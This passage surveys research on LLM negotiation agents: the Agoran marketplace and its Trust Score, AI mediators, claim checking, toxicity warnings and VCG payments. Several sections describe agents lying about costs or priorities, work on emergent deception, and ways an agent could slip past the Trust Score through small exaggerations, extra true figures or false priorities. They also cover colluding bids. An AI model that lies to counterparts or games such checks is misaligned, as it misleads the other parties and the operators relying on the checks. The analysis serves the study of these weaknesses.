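Chatzistefanidis and colleagues ran Agoran on a real base station through four phases: a good signal, a weak signal, a shutdown to save energy, and a return to a good signal. In the last phase, Media-Flex and Factory-Ops swapped goals. Media-Flex now needed short delays for augmented-reality gaming, and Factory-Ops needed a high data rate to upload its logs.

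According to the abstract, Agoran raised the data rate of video-type services by 37%, cut the delay of urgent services by 73% and saved 8.3% of radio capacity compared with a static baseline. Chatzistefanidis's thesis, *Agentic AI for 6G radio access network automation* (2026), gives the same figures. In the detailed results, the data rate rose by up to 66%, with Factory-Ops going from 35 to 58 Mbps. Media-Flex's delay fell from 5.7 to 1.5 milliseconds.

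The static baseline keeps the agreement from the first phase, so both gains compare a tenant's new deal with one designed for its old goal. Meanwhile, Media-Flex's data rate fell from 60 to 38 Mbps and Factory-Ops's delay rose from 1.5 to 5.7 milliseconds. The total agreed data rate was about 133 Mbps in the first phase and 134 in the last. Exchanging their old allocations would have given the two tenants almost the same result without a search program, a mediator or a language model.

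The saving in radio capacity covers only Factory-Ops, which used 24% less than the baseline when demand was low and 16% more when demand was high. The demonstration also includes the shutdown, when any system that could switch off would have saved capacity.

These results show that updating an agreement is useful when needs change, but not that negotiation finds better terms than a simpler update would. A more informative baseline would update the agreement at the same moments by picking one of the three offers at random. In the first phase, a random pick would have produced the same total data rate and delay as the agents did, but would usually have used more power.

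### Mediators that steer a conversation

Agoran's mediator waits for its turn and then proposes an offer. A human mediator also has to decide when to interrupt and what to say. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate the discount on a new drug, among other terms. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, each with a ranking of the options on every topic, and GPT-4.1 played the mediator.

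The researchers compared a generic mediator, a "socially intelligent" one and no mediator. The socially intelligent mediator looks for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and communication breakdowns. If a problem is urgent enough, the mediator drafts three possible responses and uses the one it rates most effective.

After each turn, GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 1 how much each pair of parties agreed on each topic. The score covers shared goals, understanding, acceptance of terms, tone and ways of making decisions. "Consensus change" is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. The researchers also varied how the parties behaved.

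| Behaviour of the parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| No special instructions | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

In the hardest setting, where the parties compete, the socially intelligent mediator raised consensus change to 10.65%, compared with 7.01% for the generic mediator, which was hardly better than no mediator. Liu and colleagues highlight the difference between the two mediators in the version they published in 2026.

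When the parties preferred to settle easy topics first, both mediators reduced consensus change, and the socially intelligent one, which intervened sooner and more often, reduced it more. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. They also saw mediators bring hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers consensus at first but may lead to a better deal later. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, and the table doesn't show how much the results varied, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

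GPT-4.1's ratings of how well each intervention addressed the parties' problems also had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then improved. In a comparison on one exercise, consensus changed by 9.34% with o4-mini as mediator, 8.99% with GPT-4.1 and 4.71% with Claude Sonnet 4.

None of these figures measures efficiency. The consensus score would rise if the parties agreed on a deal that left value unused, or if a persuasive mediator talked one of them into terms worse than its fallback. The parties had only rankings, so nobody could calculate the joint value of their deals, but the researchers could have checked whether another combination of options would have suited everyone better. The consensus scores are also imprecise. Human judges comparing pairs of excerpts agreed with GPT-4.1 on which group was closer to consensus only 63% of the time.

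*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of the deals. It counts the points each side earns in buyer-seller disputes with AI or human mediators. The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Joint gains were higher with AI mediators, and sellers earned more points with them in disputes with plenty of room for mutually beneficial trades. The suggested trade-offs plausibly explain these results, since LLM agents often overlook such trades when they negotiate alone. But the study didn't vary the suggestions separately, and the AI mediators also asked more questions, requested more evidence and listened more actively.

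## Checking agents' claims and penalising false ones

The AI mediators in the buyer-seller disputes asked for more evidence than human mediators did, but asking helps only if the evidence exists. If A's agent says that the pool holds eight units of compute, the operator can look up the real figure, which is six. But the operator has no record to check the agent's claim that compute matters most to A.

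### Which claims an operator can check

| Claim | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| "The pool holds eight units of compute" | The operator's own records |
| "My delay is 12 milliseconds" | Network measurements |
| "This offer fits the supply" | Adding up the shares |
| "I can get a utility of 20 elsewhere" | At best, a binding quote from another provider |
| "Compute is my priority" | Nothing the operator can observe |

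*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes such a check for customer service. The checker lists every factual claim an agent made in a conversation and compares each one with the company's policy. An invented fee counts as a false claim even if the agent was right to refuse what the customer wanted. Steering the customer towards another option or leaving something out does not count as a false claim, so an agent can pass the check and still mislead.

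Private values are harder to check. In some of their bargaining games, Erdogan and colleagues told both agents in the prompt that a verifier had confirmed that a profitable price existed, without revealing either side's limit. Outside an experiment, a verifier would have to learn both limits from the parties, who might lie.

This confirmation also wouldn't have exposed the seller that falsely called an offer of 25 "below my cost". The buyer valued the item at 26.6, so it would have learned only that the seller's cost was below 26.6. A cost of 25.5, for example, would have been consistent with both the confirmation and the seller's claim.

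A network operator could ask to see the instructions a tenant gave its agent, but the tenant could have put a false figure in them.

### How Agoran's Trust Score works

Agoran's Trust Score checks the claims that an operator can verify. After an agent picks one of the three offers on the menu and explains its choice, a program rates the message from 0 to 1. The program uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so that people can trace how it arrived at a score. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues define the score as

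T = 0.15S + 0.85C

where S rates the agent's decision and C its communication. The decision score is

S = 1 − (Dₒ + Dᵢ + Dₘ)/3.

Dₒ is 1 if the offer isn't on the list of valid offers and 0 otherwise. Dᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to measure how far the choice departs from the agent's stated goals. Dₘ is 1 if the agent disagrees with the mediator's recommendation and 0 if it agrees.

The communication score is

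C = 0.8F + 0.1L + 0.1E.

F is the score for numerical accuracy. L is the score for logic, which rises for words such as "because" and for mentions of goals, and falls for contradictions. E is the score for language, including technical vocabulary and varied sentences. Numerical accuracy makes up 80% of the communication score and 68% of the overall score.

To calculate F, the program extracts every figure about network performance or cost from the explanation and compares it with the true value. The relative error ε is the difference between the two, divided by the true value. F is the average of 1 − ε over all the figures, minus a penalty for each figure that is too far off, and it can't fall below 0.

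| Error in a figure | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 0 |
| Over 15%, up to 50% | 0.1 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 0.3 |
| Over 100% | 0.6 |

Suppose an agent picks a valid offer that fits its goals but disagrees with the mediator. Its logic and language get full marks. It states one figure correctly, but gives a second as either 60 or 120 when it should be 50.

| | States 60 | States 120 |
|---|---|---|
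| Error | 20% | 140% |
| Average of 1 − ε over both figures | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Penalty | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy, F | 0.8 | 0 |
| Communication, C | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Decision, S | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trust Score, T | 0.81 | 0.27 |

In the second case, the average minus the penalty is −0.3, which the program raises to 0, so the agent keeps only the points for its decision, logic and language.

### What the score rewards and what it misses

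An agent that disagrees with the mediator loses 0.05 points from its Trust Score, even if it has a good reason. In Agoran's demonstration, IoT-Sense would have paid a quarter less under offer 3 than under offer 2, which the mediator recommended. If its agent had held out for offer 3, it would have lost points even though it was representing its owner well.

The deduction is small, but it is the same as for an invalid offer. An agent could fail all three tests of its decision and still score 0.85 if it communicated perfectly, which is higher than the score of the agent that stated 60 instead of 50. Agoran has to enforce the list of valid offers separately, because an agent can score highly with an offer that isn't on it.

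Small exaggerations lower an agent's score only slightly. If the agent in the example had stated 57 instead of 50, it would have avoided the penalty and scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for complete accuracy. An agent can also reduce the effect of one false figure by stating more true ones. With nine correct figures instead of one, the agent that stated 60 would have an accuracy of 0.88 instead of 0.8. If an agent states no figures, the program has nothing to average, and the formula doesn't cover this case.

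The biggest gap in these checks is false claims about priorities. Suppose A's agent correctly says that the pool holds six units of each resource but falsely claims that compute matters most to A. Every figure the program can check is right, so the agent gets a perfect accuracy score. B may still overlook the trade that would raise both tenants from 12 to 18. If the agent then makes choices that fit the false priority, comparing those choices with its stated goals won't reveal the lie either.

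The same gap affects the demands that agents submit before the talks. To check them, the program would need the tenant's actual requirements. The bid limits in *Symbiotic Agents* also have this problem, because an agent can move them by exaggerating its demand.

### An agent that complies but gets its figures wrong

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues gave several models the same negotiation inputs, scored their messages and converted all results to a scale from 0 to 5.

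| Model | Decisions | Communication | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.88 | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4.44 | 3.86 | 3.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.33 | 2.06 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 5.00 | 1.53 | 2.05 |

The fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model got full marks for its decisions, meaning it always chose a valid offer and agreed with the mediator. But it had the lowest communication score of all the models tested, at 1.53 out of 5. Under the published weights, that score implies an average accuracy between 0.13 and 0.38 out of 1, depending on its logic and language scores.

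Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's negotiations seems to have taught the small model which choices to make but not how to justify them correctly. Its decision score rose from 3.33 to 5.00, while its communication score fell from 2.06 to 1.53. A system that scored only decisions would rank this model above GPT-4.1.

The model also looks better when a judge rates the whole conversation. GPT-4o rated its negotiations 3.9 out of 5, against 5.0 for GPT-4.1, and three human raters gave it 3.1 against 4.8. *Agoran* reports in its abstract that the small model recovers about 80% of GPT-4.1's decision quality. That figure matches GPT-4o's rating, but by Trust Score the model reaches only 42% of GPT-4.1's result.

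Wrong figures probably did little damage here, because the agents could only choose from offers that a program had already checked. Such figures would matter more if another agent relied on them to value an offer.

Agoran's design lets only trusted decisions through to the other agents, but this experiment scored messages without testing whether blocking the bad ones leads to better deals. Only showing the scores to other agents may not change much, since Sarker and colleagues found that agents often judge correctly whom to trust but don't use much of that knowledge.

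### Warnings to toxic agents

Agoran also has a separate language model that looks for toxic or manipulative messages. In the full design, an offending agent can receive a warning or a fine that temporarily reduces its influence, and a constructive agent can earn credits. The experiment tested only the warning.

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues had groups of five agents, with the personalities from *MAESTRO*, negotiate for up to ten rounds, and measured how far each agent's proposal was from the emerging consensus. In the final rounds, this distance was about 20% smaller for toxic agents that received warnings than for toxic agents that didn't. In another 100 runs with at most four rounds, the warnings added no more than 0.4 seconds to the median time.

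The researchers tested the detector on 450 messages, of which 270 were toxic. The harder test mixed toxic agents with disagreeable ones, which object often but don't manipulate.

| Other agents in the test | Toxic messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21 of 270 | 1 of 180 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Disagreeable | 40 of 270 | 12 of 180 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

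Precision is the share of flagged messages that really were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic messages that the detector flagged. The precision of 0.95 depends on how common toxic messages are, and they made up 60% of this test. If 5% of 1,000 messages were toxic and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 43 toxic messages and 63 that were merely disagreeable. Most warnings would then go to agents that were doing their job by bargaining hard for their owners.

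The experiment provides little evidence about false claims, because a polite lie isn't toxic. It also measures distance from a consensus rather than efficiency, so a warning that moves a toxic agent closer to the others may make the result less one-sided without making it more efficient.

### A message-checking layer between agents

Agoran's checks are specific to one marketplace. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a layer that could work wherever agents exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a communication standard introduced by Google. A2A specifies how agents find each other and pass on tasks, but not what makes an offer valid.

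The layer is a program that reads each message before the other agent receives it. If the message breaks a firm rule, for instance by referring to a deadline that has passed, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If the message is allowed but suspicious, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the program forwards it with a note. It also logs every message and check.

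One of the printed rules would block ordinary counteroffers if a program applied it literally. Under this rule, the shares the two agents request in their latest proposals may not add up to more than the whole. If one agent asked for 60% of a resource, the other could not counter by asking for 50%, even though the agents are negotiating to settle such disagreements.

The August 2026 paper reports results, though parts of it read like a plan. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide two resources, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, one agent values the first resource at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred resource yields a joint value of 400, while splitting both resources equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

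The agents negotiated in free text, in a structured format, or in a structured format with the checking layer. Each condition had 30 trials per model. The table shows the average share of the maximum joint value in successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Free text | Structured | Structured and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
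| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

Checking barely changed the average: it rose 2.4 percentage points for one model and fell 0.7 for the other, both small enough to be due to chance. But it made the smaller model's results much more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao say that this effect held for both models, but the drop in spread from 6.6 to 5.8 for Llama 4 Scout could easily be chance too. They had planned to count how often the layer intervened and changed an outcome, but they don't report that count.

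All the structured negotiations ended in agreement, compared with 90% to 93% of those in free text. Some of the difference arose because the program that read the free text missed agreements. The researchers reread three apparent failures and found that two were agreements. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, but the program only recognised it on its own line.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, but only one of 24 trials succeeded. The researchers used up their access to the model before they could test the other conditions. They also found that their program gave agents the same instructions in every condition, so comparing the conditions would have been meaningless anyway.

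The layer checks whether messages follow the format and rules of the negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that it can't detect manipulation in messages that do. An equal split also breaks no rule, even when a much better trade exists, which may be why the averages barely moved.

### Payments that make honesty pay

An operator can use rules under which participants gain nothing by lying about their private values, instead of trying to detect the lies. The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Participants report how much they value each outcome, and a program picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

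In an auction for one item, this means the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value the item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid honestly, the third wins, pays 65 and gains 25. Bidding 120 instead would make a difference only if a rival bid between 90 and 120, and the winner would then pay more than the item was worth to it. Bidding below 90 wouldn't lower its payment, but could lose it a profitable purchase.

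The same method works for tenants A and B if they can pay in money that both value equally. With honest reports, A gets all the bandwidth and B gets all the compute. Without A, B would get everything, which is worth 24 to it. With A, B gets only the compute, worth 18, so A pays the difference of 6. B pays 6 for the same reason. The table shows what happens to A if it lies and B is honest.

| A's report | A receives | A pays | A's utility after payment |
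|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: bandwidth 3, compute 1 | All the bandwidth | 6 | 12 |
| Compute worth 5 instead of 1 | Everything | 24 | 0 |
| Bandwidth worth 0.5 instead of 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Language models don't always follow these incentives. Albayaydh and Zhao ran the 40–65–90 auction 30 times with each of their two models. The bidder that valued the item most always won. Its bid was exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors were harmless because the second-highest value was only 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost the item to a rival bidding 80.

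In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found similar errors in four older models that bid for items worth up to $49. On average, the models bid between $0.50 and $5.30 below their value, and some bids were $10 to $20 off. The bids improved when the price rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in. Explaining the possible payoffs also helped, but asking the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made their play worse overall.

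More capable models need less help. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value for the item in this type of auction, whereas people tend to bid too much.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the more basic objection that VCG assumes each participant has one fixed set of values, whereas a language model can report different preferences when its prompt changes. The objection matters less if the agent acts for a tenant whose own values are fixed, because reporting those values honestly is still the tenant's best choice. But the agent has to turn the tenant's wishes into numbers, and although VCG removes a motive for lying about them, it doesn't stop the agent from hallucinating. If the numbers are wrong, the program will optimise for the wrong goal.

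The payments also leave A and B with 12 each, which an equal split would have given them for free. The other 12 goes to the operator. If the operator refunded half of all payments to each tenant, they would have 18 each, but a tenant could then gain by lying. A could claim that compute was worth 2.9 a unit, which would raise B's payment from 6 to 17.4 and A's refund from 6 to 11.7.

The tenants could also collude. If A reported that compute was worth nothing to it and B reported the same about bandwidth, each would still get its preferred resource and neither would pay. The division would be efficient, but the operator would lose its income.

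When the parties own what they trade, VCG instead pays out more than it collects. If it had governed the failed sale between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1, the buyer would have paid the seller's cost of 22.4, and the seller would have received the buyer's value of 26.6. The seller would have had no reason to exaggerate its cost, because its payment would have depended only on the buyer's report. But somebody else would have had to contribute the difference of 4.2, which equals the two parties' combined gain from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem means that, under its conditions, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale without some subsidy.
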